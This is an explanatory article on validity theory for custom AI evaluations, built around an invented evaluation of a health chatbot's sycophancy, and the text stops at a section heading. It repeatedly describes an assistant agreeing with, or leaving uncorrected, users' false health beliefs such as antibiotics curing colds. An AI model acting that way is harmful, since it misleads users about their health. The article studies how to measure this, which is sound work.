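# Validity in measurement: construct, content and convergent validity in custom evaluations of AI systems

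## What does it mean for an evaluation of an AI system to be valid?

An evaluation of an AI system turns the system's behaviour into scores. Somebody gives the system prompts or tasks, a person or a program scores the responses, and a team treats the scores as a measure of a property such as honesty or skill at tax law. A benchmark is an evaluation that many teams share, while a custom evaluation is a set of items that one team writes for its own purpose, usually because no benchmark measures the property it cares about. Governments have begun to encourage custom evaluations. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a draft method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organisations that want to build their own.

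The validity of an evaluation is the degree to which evidence supports reading its scores as measures of the named property for a stated use. Validation is the work of gathering evidence for or against that reading. Psychologists and educational testers have argued for about a century over whether scores measure what they are supposed to, and anyone who writes a custom evaluation of an AI system faces the same question.

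### Forty false health beliefs

Suppose a company runs a health assistant, a chatbot that answers medical questions from the public. The company worries about sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Its staff write 40 items. In each, a user states a false health belief, for instance that antibiotics cure colds and that she will therefore finish an old packet, and the assistant replies. A judge model, meaning an AI model that scores another system's answers, gives the reply a 1 if the assistant gives way to the belief and a 0 if it corrects her. The assistant gives way on 14 of the 40 items, so it scores 35%. The company has decided to release the assistant only if it scores 20% or lower. (The example and all its numbers are invented.)

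Ordinary talk about "the sycophancy eval" conflates items, scores, the construct and the decision. An item is one prompt with its scoring rule, and it yields a score of 0 or 1. The 35% is the average of 40 such scores. Sycophancy is the construct, the property that the scores stand for. Nobody can observe it directly, and the staff have seen only replies. The decision to release or hold back requires a threshold as well as a score, and somebody had to choose 20%.

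The staff also had to define "sycophancy." The word can cover praising bad poems or giving in when a user pushes back, but they chose a narrower meaning, agreement with a false health belief that the user has stated. In *Measurement Validity*, the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001) call the full range of meanings the "background concept" and the explicit definition the "systematized concept." These are the top two of four levels, followed by indicators and then scores.

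### Consistent scores can be consistently wrong

Reliability is the consistency of scores when a team repeats, rewords or rescores the measurement. Suppose the company runs its 40 items five times and counts 14, 13, 14, 15 and 14 replies that endorse the user's false belief (invented numbers). This consistency is not evidence that the items measure sycophancy. The assistant may have endorsed the belief about antibiotics because it lacks the medical facts. It would then give the same wrong answer every time, and its scores would be as steady as a sycophantic assistant's.

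Consistency across reruns is also the easiest kind of reliability to achieve. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology* of research that treats language models as psychological subjects, separates test-retest reliability (same prompts, another occasion) from parallel-forms reliability (different wording, same meaning). Language models can do badly on parallel-forms reliability, and five runs of identical prompts would not reveal it. In one experiment Lin describes, Oh and Demberg relabelled the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", which reversed many of the moral preferences that an earlier study had reported for GPT models. In other work Lin cites, changes as slight as extra spaces or different punctuation moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

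The choice of items adds further error. The company's staff wrote 40 false beliefs out of the thousands they could have written. If those 40 were a random sample, the standard error of a 35% score would be √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40), or about 7.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 20% to 50%. Adding items would narrow that interval, but rerunning the same 40 would not. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

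The relationship between reliability and validity is less settled than textbooks tend to suggest. Adcock and Collier describe two accounts. On the first, validity concerns only systematic error, so scores that scatter widely can still be valid if they are right on average. On the second, widely scattered scores can't be valid, so reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. Adcock and Collier take neither side and focus on systematic error. The disagreement matters much less once the use of the scores is specified. Scatter between runs mostly cancels out if the company averages fifty runs to follow a trend over a year, but it directly affects a release decision based on a single run.

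### From four types of validity to one

The American Psychological Association (APA) issued the first official recommendations on testing in the United States in 1954, and the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) followed in 1955 (Camara, 2014, *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, briefing slides). The APA's committee divided validity into four types, and two of its members explained the division in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955).

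Predictive validity is the correlation between a test and a later outcome that the tester cares about, called the criterion. For example, an employer might have applicants manipulate blocks to predict how well they will do a job. Concurrent validity is the correlation between a test and a criterion measured at about the same time. A school might check it before replacing dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test. A tester establishes content validity by defining a universe of tasks and sampling the test items from it systematically. The committee introduced construct validity for tests of qualities for which no criterion or universe of tasks is accepted as an entirely adequate definition.

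Sycophancy is one of the remaining cases. The company could ask clinicians to read real conversations and rate how sycophantic the assistant was, but the ratings would be another imperfect measure. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar case, in which a psychiatrist's rating of "compulsive rigidity" is the criterion for a test based on counting dots in a figure. The psychiatrist rated an easy-going patient as rigid because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good or poor a sample of rigidity as straightening a blotter, so it is arbitrary to call one the test and the other the criterion. Checking the criterion against another criterion would start an endless regress.

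Cronbach and Meehl proposed treating the meaning of a score as a hypothesis. They imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety does require interpretation, because X might just as well measure academic ambition. In their example, X also correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, while its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which is evidence against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations its nomological network, and they hold that a claim to measure the construct is only as good as the predictions that follow from the network.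 A prediction may fail because the test is bad, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was poor, and the failure alone is not enough to determine which. An investigator who changes the theory to fit the result therefore needs new data to support the revised theory.

They also doubted that one coefficient could sum up construct validity, and showed how to bound it instead. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower bound on the share that creativity explains. This puts the share between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than simply calling the test "valid".

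Meanwhile, scholars kept adding types of validity, and Adcock and Collier found 37 different adjectives attached to the word, from "a priori" to "trait". A worse problem was that testers had matched each kind of test with its own type of validity, such as content validity for achievement tests. Reformers began to reject this habit in the 1970s, according to Shepard (2016). A tester who checked only the matching type could miss other flaws. For example, pupils who read English slowly can lose marks on a mathematics exam even if it covers the syllabus perfectly.

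In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick unified the reforms by treating validity as one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. Construct validity had once been the category for whatever the other types of validity didn't cover. In Lin's summary, it became the single argument to which every kind of evidence contributes. Content reviews and correlations with outcomes were still used, now as evidence in that argument.

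### Five sources of evidence

AERA, APA and NCME adopted this unified view in their joint *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional guidance on testing in the United States. In the 2014 edition's chapter *Validity*, their committee calls validity "a unitary concept" and deliberately avoids the terms "content validity" and "predictive validity". The 2014 edition still appears to be the latest. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the people revising it, NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a session on the revision for April 2026, and AERA, APA and NCME's download page, *Open Access files*, has nothing newer.

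The committee describes five sources of evidence. For the health assistant they might lead to these questions:

| Source of evidence | A question about the 40 items (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the beliefs span the topics that users raise, or do 30 of the 40 concern vaccines? |
| Response processes | Does the assistant agree because the user holds the belief, or because it lacks the facts? |
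| Internal structure | If sycophancy is a single tendency, do versions of the assistant that give way on one item tend to give way on the others? |
| Relations to other variables | Do versions that score high also give way more often in real conversations that clinicians have rated? |
| Consequences | After the company trains the assistant to lower its score, does it start to contradict true beliefs too? |

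Response processes include how the scorer arrives at a score. In the committee's example, an essay marker lets handwriting influence a grade for content. A judge model that scores a polite tone as agreement would make the same sort of error.

Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency may lower validity, and that correlations among items support an interpretation only if the theory of the construct implies that the items should correlate. Many people still assume that the items of a good test should correlate strongly with each other, so evidence on internal structure is easy to misread.

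The committee had the most trouble with consequences, and decided that a bad outcome of testing bears on validity only when it can be traced to one of two faults. Construct underrepresentation is the failure of a test to capture important aspects of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance is the influence on scores of things foreign to it. Suppose an employer's test leads to different hiring rates for two groups. This counts against the interpretation of the scores if the test demands sophisticated reading for a job that needs only basic literacy, but not by itself if the groups differ in skills the job really needs. The company's items have a similar weakness. All 40 beliefs are false, so an assistant that contradicts everybody about everything earns a perfect 0%. If training on the score produces such an assistant, that outcome can be traced to the items. If users instead leave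 because honest correction annoys them, the company has a commercial problem that doesn't affect what the score means.

A team does not need all five kinds of evidence every time. The committee advises writing down the propositions that an interpretation depends on and finding support for each. Michael Kane developed this approach into a full method of validation by argument. Strong support for one proposition does not support the others. For example, the company may show that its items cover the right topics and still not know whether ignorance explains the score.

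This theory was developed for human test takers, and Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people. Lin thinks that the framework also applies to language models, though its constructs don't automatically do so. Even a questionnaire with decades of evidence behind it has to be validated from scratch when the respondent is a model, because changing the respondent changes what the score could mean. For example, some models agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", and it is hard to name a trait that those two answers would measure.

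### Why "this benchmark is valid" is incomplete

The 2014 committee calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Cronbach and Meehl had made the same point almost sixty years earlier: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The distinction matters because people might want to draw several different conclusions from the same 14 replies out of 40.

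An engineer might conclude that the current version gives way less readily than last month's, which scored 50% (another invented number). For that comparison, the items can be much harder than anything real users write, since both versions faced the same ones. A journalist might conclude that the assistant confirms the false beliefs of a third of users who have them. That claim needs items that resemble real conversations in topic and difficulty, and the engineer's evidence doesn't support it. A researcher might conclude that the model is sycophantic in general, which would require results from outside medicine. The company's release rule depends on another claim, that an assistant scoring below 20% is safe enough, which studying the items alone could not establish.

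In an example the committee gives, a school district tests children before kindergarten and holds back those with low scores. If high scorers do better at kindergarten tasks, the evidence supports reading the scores as predictions of readiness. It does not support the further claim that holding children back is best for them, because low scorers might gain the most from going. The two claims need different evidence even though the use is the same. According to the committee, a test's developer must support the interpretations and uses it proposes, and anyone who puts the test to a different use must supply the evidence for that use. A team that reuses the 40 items to evaluate a legal assistant therefore needs evidence that they are valid for that purpose.

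Published benchmarks often fall short of this. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 and found that 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, on a generous count that could include an author's suggestion that a design better captured users' intentions. About 78% defined what they measured, and nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as harmlessness. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it does not assess the evaluations that companies write for their own use, which are not peer reviewed.

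Not everyone accepts that use belongs in the definition of validity. Bandalos (2018), in the textbook chapter *Validity*, concedes that no definition satisfies everyone, while Shepard defends the 2014 wording, arguing that interpretation and use form one idea rather than a sequence of steps. Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a much shorter account in 2004. As Lin reports it, a measure is valid if the attribute exists in the system and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score. On their view, the 40 items are valid if the assistant has a tendency to give way to users and that tendency produces the 35%, whatever the company does with the number.

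## Can one standard cover both numerical scores and qualitative judgements?

Validity theory developed around test scores, and the health company's 35% is a score of that kind. But companies also learn about their assistants by having someone read conversations and sort them into categories. An analyst who labels a conversation "gave way" hasn't produced a number, but she can still be wrong about what she read.

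Political scientists who studied democracy divided their work in the same way. Some scored every country on a numerical scale, others studied a few countries closely and classified them, and each camp was sceptical of the other's tools. Adcock and Collier wrote *Measurement Validity* to give both camps one standard. They did not think the scepticism came from irreconcilable differences of method.

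### Four levels, with movement in both directions

The third level of Adcock and Collier's scheme, after the background concept and the systematized concept, is the indicator. They use the term for any systematic scoring procedure, whether a simple measure, a complex index, or the rules a qualitative researcher uses to classify cases. The fourth level is the scores for the cases, and they count the results of classification as scores, so "gave way" is a score just as 1 is.

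Researchers move down the levels through three tasks. In conceptualization, they derive an explicit definition from the background concept. In operationalization, they turn the definition into an indicator, and in scoring, they apply the indicator to cases. They also move back up the levels, and may refine the indicator after seeing the scores, modify the definition in light of both, and occasionally rethink the background concept.

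Validity concerns only the lower three levels. For Adcock and Collier, measurement is valid when researchers can meaningfully interpret the scores in terms of the systematized concept. They give the example of Mexico before its long-dominant party lost the presidency in 2000. Suppose a researcher gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy and a colleague objects. The colleague may think the scale poorly captures democracy as the researcher defined it, which is an objection to validity. Or he may think the definition itself is wrong. Joseph Schumpeter, for instance, defined democracy by its procedures, and his critics want the definition to include social and economic outcomes. Adcock and Collier consider that debate important but outside measurement validity.

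They separate disputes about definition from disputes about validity because a contested word has no single meaning to check a score against. A measure of "democracy" in general might be valid for some of the word's meanings and invalid for others. The same is true of sycophancy. A critic who complains that the company ignored flattery about bad poems disputes the definition, while one who finds that the judge model marks corrections as agreement disputes the validity.

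Researchers are still not free to define their terms however they like. At any given time people attach a fairly stable range of meanings to a concept, and anyone who strays outside it risks being misunderstood. Adcock and Collier also warn against claiming that the background concept rules out all rival definitions, which they think happened too often in the argument over whether democracy is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. They want more than a one-sentence definition, because a proper account covers the parts of the concept and its relations to neighbouring concepts. The company's definition of sycophancy is one sentence long, and it soon causes problems.

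### The same questions with different tools

For each of three types of validation, Adcock and Collier pose a basic question that a researcher can answer with or without statistics.

In content validation, a researcher checks whether an indicator leaves out anything essential to the systematized concept or includes anything that doesn't belong. Pamela Paxton found an omission when she compared several prominent scholars' definitions of democracy with the indicators they used. The definitions in effect required universal suffrage, but the indicators considered only whether men could vote. Paxton took the definitions as given, so nobody could dismiss her criticism as a disagreement about what democracy means. When she built an indicator that included women's suffrage, the findings changed substantially. The example concerns classifying countries as democracies or non-democracies, so it applies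 directly to qualitative work.

Tatu Vanhanen's numerical scale included the percentage of votes won by all parties other than the largest, to capture political competition. Kenneth Bollen and Michael Coppedge objected that this percentage also reflects a different concept, the structure of the party system. A country with two large parties and one with six small ones may hold equally free elections and still get quite different percentages.

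Qualitative researchers often use their knowledge of particular cases to judge an indicator, which Adcock and Collier call case-oriented content validation. Some scholars had suggested that a democracy's capacity to withstand severe crises shows how consolidated it is. Guillermo O'Donnell pointed out that some Latin American democracies would then count as more consolidated than those of southern Europe, which he took to be absurd. His argument requires no data set, but it depends on readers trusting a judgement about particular countries more than the proposed indicator. A reader who doesn't share that judgement can conclude instead that the Latin American democracies were more consolidated than people thought.

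Convergent and discriminant validation tests whether indicators of one systematized concept agree with each other, and agree less with indicators of other concepts. Bollen argued that voter turnout measures political participation, which he considered distinct from democracy. His view was supported by turnout's weak correlation with other proposed indicators of democracy. A researcher studying only a handful of countries can't learn much from correlations, but she can still check whether two classification procedures, or two kinds of source, sort the countries in the same way. She may also know the countries well enough to explain the exceptions.

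In nomological validation, a researcher takes a reasonably well-established causal hypothesis and tests whether it still holds when she scores the cases with a new indicator. Adcock and Collier's mnemonic is "Assume the Hypothesis, Evaluate the Measure." Zachary Elkins used the democratic peace hypothesis, which holds that democracies are about as prone to conflict as other states but do not fight each other. He found strong support for it with a graded measure of democracy, but no statistically significant support with a yes-or-no measure. Other researchers had already shown that the yes-or-no measure was strongly associated with graded ones, so checking only whether the measures agreed would have missed this difference.

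Arend Lijphart reasoned similarly about a single country. He classified India as a consociational democracy, one in which the leaders of rival communities share power, and supported this by observing that the factors that usually produce such democracies were present in India. Both arguments risk being circular. Once researchers have used a hypothesis to validate a measure, they can't use the measure to test that hypothesis, and Adcock and Collier say they must test other hypotheses instead.

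### Sycophancy at all four levels

The company could measure sycophancy with its 40 items, or it could have an analyst read transcripts from a trial with volunteers. The table takes both procedures through the four levels. (Everything in it is invented.)

| Level | Numerical scoring | Reading transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "sycophancy", from flattery to giving in under pressure | The same |
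| Systematized concept | Agreement with a false health belief that the user has stated | The same |
| Indicator | 40 written prompts and a rule by which a judge model gives each reply 1 or 0 | Written rules for sorting 60 conversations, in each of which a volunteer states a false health belief, into "gave way" and "corrected" |
| Scores | 14 ones and 26 zeros, reported as 35% | 60 labels, each with the passage that supports it |

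Because the top two rows are the same, the company can treat the two procedures as rival indicators of one concept. The analyst can ask all three of Adcock and Collier's questions about her own work. Do her rules cover the various ways an assistant can agree with somebody? If she asks the volunteers afterwards what they thought the assistant was telling them, do their answers match her labels? And if the staff already have good evidence that assistants give way more readily to users who push back, do her "gave way" labels appear more often in conversations where users push back?

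Then she comes to a transcript that fits neither label. A volunteer writes that antibiotics cure colds and that she plans to finish an old packet. The assistant replies that colds are miserable, recommends rest and fluids, and hopes the volunteer feels better soon, without agreeing with her or correcting her.

The analyst could repair the rubric. She might decide that the reply amounts to agreement, because the volunteer has just announced her plan and the assistant doesn't object. In that case she can keep the definition and add a line to the sorting rules saying that letting a plan pass counts as agreeing with the belief behind it. Or she might decide that silence isn't agreement, but that the reply is objectionable for the same reason agreement would be, because the assistant has spared the user an unwelcome truth. Then she has to change the definition to something like "agreeing with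 a false health belief that the user has stated, or leaving it uncorrected."

Adcock and Collier call this kind of change to a definition a "friendly amendment", since it keeps the idea behind the definition and captures it better. In their example, some countries in Central and South America had free or relatively free elections, but the military kept "reserved domains" over which the elected governments had little authority. Measures based on procedural definitions could give these countries high scores for democracy, which seemed wrong even to scholars who liked procedural definitions. Some of them therefore added a requirement that the elected government have a reasonable degree of power to rule. The amendment became widely accepted in that tradition, although people still argued about how to score particular countries.

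The analyst's amendment affects the numerical evaluation as well. The judge model could only choose between 1 and 0, so it must have scored any silent replies as one or the other. Suppose the staff reread the 26 zeros and find five replies that never correct the belief. Under the amended definition the assistant fails 19 of the 40 items, and its score rises from 35% to 47.5% (invented numbers) although the assistant hasn't changed. Adcock and Collier recommend checking how far an amendment moves the scores, because one that hardly moves them contributes only modestly to validity. This one moves them a lot. The company can't compare the new score with last month's until it rescores last month's replies, and it should reconsider the 20% threshold, which it chose with the old definition in mind.

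A team that dislikes its score can abuse this by amending the definition until the embarrassing transcripts no longer count, and it will probably consider each change a friendly amendment. Cronbach and Meehl demand new data after a change of theory, which is a reasonable safeguard here. The analyst should apply her revised rules to all 60 conversations again, and then to some conversations she had not read when she revised the rules.

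### What changes when the system is generative AI

Two papers, mostly by researchers at Microsoft, apply the scheme to generative AI. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, keeps the four levels but renames the lower two "measurement instruments" and "measurements".

Wallach and colleagues point out that Adcock and Collier used "indicator" both for a variable that captures something observable and for the procedure that records it. They keep the word only for the variable and make it part of the systematized concept. This changes more than the names, because a definition is now incomplete until it lists the observable signs of the concept and states how to combine them.

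They use text that demeans social groups as an example. A phrase like "dehumanizing or offensive associations" is still too vague. A team would have to choose the groups, consult fields such as sociolinguistics, and list particular linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. It might then define the amount of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur. It would wait until then to decide whether sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers should do the counting.

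People who can't follow a classifier or a scoring script can still argue about a list of patterns. Members of the groups might notice, for example, that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues contrast this with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, whose makers appear to have gone straight from a loose definition to instructions for crowdworkers. The crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas of a stereotype, which could conflict, for example over whether a true generalisation about a group is one. The health company similarly wrote its items without first listing the observable signs of sycophancy. If its staff had made that list, somebody would probably have asked what to do about an assistant that says nothing about the belief.

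Wallach and colleagues depart from Adcock and Collier by applying their seven "lenses" of validity to the definition as well as to the instruments. For them, content validity covers both whether the instruments match the systematized concept and whether the systematized concept reflects the most salient aspects of the background concept. Adcock and Collier had put the second question outside validity. Collier kept to this position in *Rival Strategies of Validation* (Seawright and Collier, 2014), where he and Seawright consider it unproductive to speak of "conceptual validity" because the choice of a definition depends on theoretical and normative issues.

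The validity of a custom evaluation depends a lot on what the team calls its score. If a company reports that its assistant agreed with 35% of false health beliefs, a critic who cares about flattery has no grounds to question the measure's validity. If the company reports "35% sycophancy", readers will assume the number covers everything the word ordinarily means, including flattery, and the evidence doesn't support that reading. The company can fix this by renaming the score, without needing a theory of conceptual validity.

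The companion paper, *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024), mostly extends the scheme. It describes a measurement task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. A team has to take each of these four elements, not just the concept, from a vague idea to an explicit definition, then to a procedure, and finally to a result.

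Their example is ChatSearch, a hypothetical search engine that answers in conversation. Red teamers, who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, have found that ChatSearch can produce stereotypes, and the product team wants to know how common they are in ordinary use. If the team draws its sample from the red-teaming sessions, it will probably overestimate the prevalence by a wide margin, however good its definition of a stereotype. The definition of an instance also matters, because an annotator who sees only the system's answer may label it differently from one who also sees the user's question. The four elements affect one another too. If the estimates vary too much, for instance, the team may need to change how it samples or even the annotation procedure.

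In the health assistant example, the 40 items and the 60 transcripts share a concept but differ in their instances and their population. The judge model's instances are single replies to prompts that the staff wrote, and the analyst's are whole conversations with volunteers. Suppose she finds that the assistant gave way in 9 of the 60 conversations, or 15% (an invented figure). The gap between 15% and 35% is not evidence that either procedure is invalid, because the staff may have written harder prompts than the volunteers did. The conversations could also have produced the higher rate, since an assistant that corrects a user in its first reply but backs down in its third would pass an item and fail a conversation.

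Sampling from ordinary use is hard when nobody is using the system yet. Wallach and colleagues note that a team can't simply replay messages from users of an older system, because what people write next depends on what the system has just told them. Some teams simulate users instead, and then have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

### Researchers who prefer other standards

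Many qualitative researchers would not accept validity as the standard for their work. Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln proposed four alternative criteria, which they collectively called trustworthiness. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base*, an online guide, pairs each with the criterion it was meant to replace: credibility with internal validity, transferability with external validity, dependability with reliability, and confirmability with objectivity.

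The conflict with Adcock and Collier is smaller than it looks. Internal validity concerns whether a causal claim holds for the cases under study, and external validity whether it generalises to others. Adcock and Collier distinguish measurement validity from both, and Guba and Lincoln pair none of their four criteria with it. The analyst could satisfy much of Guba and Lincoln's list by describing the volunteers in enough detail for readers to judge where else her findings might apply, and by letting a colleague audit her notes. She would still have to show that the assistant agreed with a false belief in the conversations she labelled "gave way".

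Guba and Lincoln also thought that their criteria better reflected the assumptions behind much qualitative research, and this objection is harder to answer. Adcock and Collier assume that once a researcher has settled on a definition, there is a fact about whether a case falls under it. Suppose one volunteer takes "hope you feel better soon" as approval of her plan and another takes it as ordinary politeness. Someone who thinks a conversation has no single correct reading will not see what the analyst's label could be a valid measure of, and will think it more honest to call the label "credible". The objection has limited force in the health example, because antibiotics don't cure colds however a conversation is read, and most transcripts show clearly whether the assistant told the user so. It would have much more force against an evaluation of whether the assistant treats people with respect.

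Others have tried to reconcile validity with qualitative research. Anthony Onwuegbuzie and Nancy Leech, in *Validity and qualitative research* (2007), prefer the term "legitimation", but their model brings together many of the types of validity that qualitative researchers had already identified. They describe 24 methods for assessing the truth value of qualitative research, and hope that using and documenting such methods will stop "validity" and "qualitative research" from seeming contradictory. Qualitative researchers also disagree about how to judge their work. *Evaluating Qualitative Research*, a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Qualitative Research*, distinguishes six positions on the question, ranging from positivist to "post-validity".

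### Is sorting transcripts measurement at all?

A different objection is that measurement is inherently quantitative. The psychologist Joel Michell holds this view, which implies that the analyst has classified 60 conversations without measuring anything. Burton-Jones and Lee (2017), in *Thinking about Measures and Measurement in Positivist Research*, reject it. They define measuring as assigning a value to a variable, and the value can be a word. A survey might give a person's intention to use new software the value 3.2, and a field study might give the richness of an email exchange the value "low". In both cases, the researcher's procedure may cover more than the concept, less than it, or something else entirely. Burton-Jones and Lee apply this equally to survey questions and to the codes that researchers attach to interview transcripts. They restrict their argument to research that assumes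 an objective reality, so it doesn't answer anyone who rejects that assumption.

Wallach and colleagues write that measurements are "necessarily quantitative", although the process of measurement can include qualitative work. This is a little awkward, because they also allow measurements on nominal scales, which are sets of categories with no order, and "gave way" and "corrected" seem to be categories of this kind. Seawright and Collier, by contrast, give nominal scales a central place in valid measurement and consider an earlier generation's low opinion of them outdated.

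This is partly a dispute about the word "measure". The analyst can agree that she classifies rather than measures, and still check her labels against her definition. Michell's argument is more troubling for people who use numerical scores. Seawright and Collier quote him as saying that psychometricians accept that psychological attributes are quantitative "in the absence of supporting evidence". The argument doesn't affect the company's 14 out of 40 as a count of replies. But when the staff read 35% as a larger amount of sycophancy than 25%, they assume that the tendency comes in amounts and that adding up the items tracks them. The analyst makes neither assumption when she sorts conversations into two piles, so if Michell is right, the judge model's score needs more defending than her labels do.

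### When the analyst and the judge model disagree

Suppose the analyst and the judge model both apply the amended rules to the same 40 replies and disagree about six of them (invented figures). They now share a concept, a set of instances and a population, so the disagreement must come from the rules or from how one of them applied the rules. Without a shared standard, the engineers might dismiss the analyst's labels as subjective, the analyst might dismiss the judge model as crude, and nobody would look at the six replies.

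Adcock and Collier want qualitative researchers to develop and compare more than one indicator of a concept, and quantitative researchers to look closely at particular cases more often. But Seawright and Collier report the criticism that focusing on what is distinctive about a few cases can obscure both the coding criteria and how those cases relate to the wider set. An analyst who reads only the strangest replies can show that the rubric sometimes fails, but to estimate how often, she needs a random sample of replies and written rules that a second reader could follow.

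None of this determines whose labels the company should trust, or how many disagreements it can tolerate. Wallach and colleagues admit that there is no definitive answer to what counts as "sufficiently valid", beyond the principle that high-stakes uses call for stronger evidence. Chouldechova and colleagues say their framework does not cover how to interpret the measurements or what decisions they should inform. If four of the six disputed replies concern somebody stopping a prescribed medicine, a company about to release a health assistant should probably not treat them as just four errors in forty.

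## Do the items cover the concept and nothing else?

The analyst and the judge model judged replies differently, but neither assessed the 40 prompts. The health company's staff had written those prompts in one afternoon, using whatever false beliefs came to mind (another invented detail). In content validation, a team checks whether its items cover every part of the systematized concept (the explicit definition it has adopted) and whether they include anything outside it.

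An evaluation can have both construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance, and writing more items in the same way fixes neither. If the staff did that, the margin of error would shrink, but the score would still be for the wrong set of beliefs.

### Drawing up a blueprint

Content validation starts with the domain, the whole range of situations the score is supposed to cover. The company's amended definition covers both agreeing with a false health belief and leaving it uncorrected, but it doesn't specify which beliefs count or how users bring them up. Adcock and Collier expect a definition to set out the concept's parts, and the company still has to do this.

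A blueprint is a table that lists those parts and assigns a number of items to each. In schools, testers often cross topics with skills. The company might cross the topic of the belief with the way the user raises it, because the second probably matters a lot. A user who asks "is that right?" invites a correction, but if she mentions the belief while asking about something else, the assistant has to volunteer one.

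The staff sort their 40 existing items into the cells, and then decide how many they would like in each. In the table, the first number in each cell is what they have and the second is what they want. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Topic of the belief | User asks for confirmation | User mentions it in passing | User plans to act on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 9 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 8 / 2 | 18 / 6 |
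| Medicines | 6 / 4 | 0 / 5 | 6 / 5 | 12 / 14 |
| Diet and supplements | 4 / 3 | 1 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 8 / 10 |
| Symptoms | 1 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 1 / 4 | 2 / 10 |

Almost half the items concern vaccines. Only two concern symptoms, such as the belief that chest pain can't be serious if it goes away, and only two have the user mention a belief in passing. These gaps were unintentional. Vaccine myths are famous, and people writing a false belief tend to write one that somebody states outright.

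The second numbers are a judgement too, and they depend on what the company will do with the score. To estimate how often the assistant fails, it should match the items to the mix of conversations it expects. To find out whether the assistant is dangerous, it needs plenty of items on symptoms even if users rarely raise them. It can do both by writing extra items for the rare cells and weighting the results afterwards:

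weighted score = Σ w_c × p_c

w_c is the share of real conversations that fall in part c of the domain, and p_c is the failure rate on the items for that part. As an invented example, suppose the assistant fails 6 of the 10 symptom items and 12 of the 30 items on the other three topics, which are treated here as one part. Its raw failure rate is 18 out of 40, or 45%. If symptoms make up only 5% of the conversations in which users state false beliefs, the weighted rate is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.40, or 41%. The company should also report the 60% failure rate on symptom items, though its standard error is about 15 percentage points because there are only ten of them.

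Next the staff have to fill the cells, ideally by systematic sampling. No complete list of false health beliefs exists, but drawing at random from partial lists, such as a pharmacist's record of customers' questions or a fact-checker's archive, is better than relying on memory. These lists also have gaps. Fact-checkers, for example, concentrate on claims that spread online, so their archives will miss many of the beliefs people learned from family.

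After that, experts rate the items and the staff revise them. The staff should then count the items in each cell again, because deleting weak items can leave a cell empty. The same can happen when a team drops items for statistical reasons, such as a low loading in a factor analysis.

### Demands that don't belong

A blueprint doesn't show whether an item also tests something other than the concept. In one of the diet items, a user believes that honey eases a cough. Some evidence supports this, so an assistant that agrees with her may be right, but agreeing still counts against it. In another item, the false belief is in the middle of a 400-word story about a family holiday. An assistant may fail this item because it reads long passages poorly rather than because it is sycophantic.

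Whether careful reading is part of the concept depends on the definition. The company counts leaving a belief uncorrected as sycophancy, so its definition covers beliefs the assistant overlooks. But the company was worried about assistants that tell people what they want to hear, and overlooking something is a different fault. The staff could shorten the story, or add "that the assistant has evidently noticed" to the definition and accept that this is harder to score.

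Bean and colleagues discuss a similar problem in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. Its makers attributed the difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and regarded arithmetic as a possible confounder, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have the benchmark accept an expression as an answer and evaluate it, because scores could otherwise differ depending on whether a team supplies a calculator. They would also measure how much reading and reasoning each contribute. They judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity from anyone who takes its scores as evidence about logical reasoning.

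An item can also test something outside the concept by requiring a specific answer format, which can be difficult to follow. Bean and colleagues found such a requirement in 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries. Similarly, if a benchmark requires facts that it isn't meant to measure, they recommend testing for those facts directly and adjusting the scores. The company's items have this problem, because correcting a false belief requires knowing that it's false.

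### Asking a panel of experts

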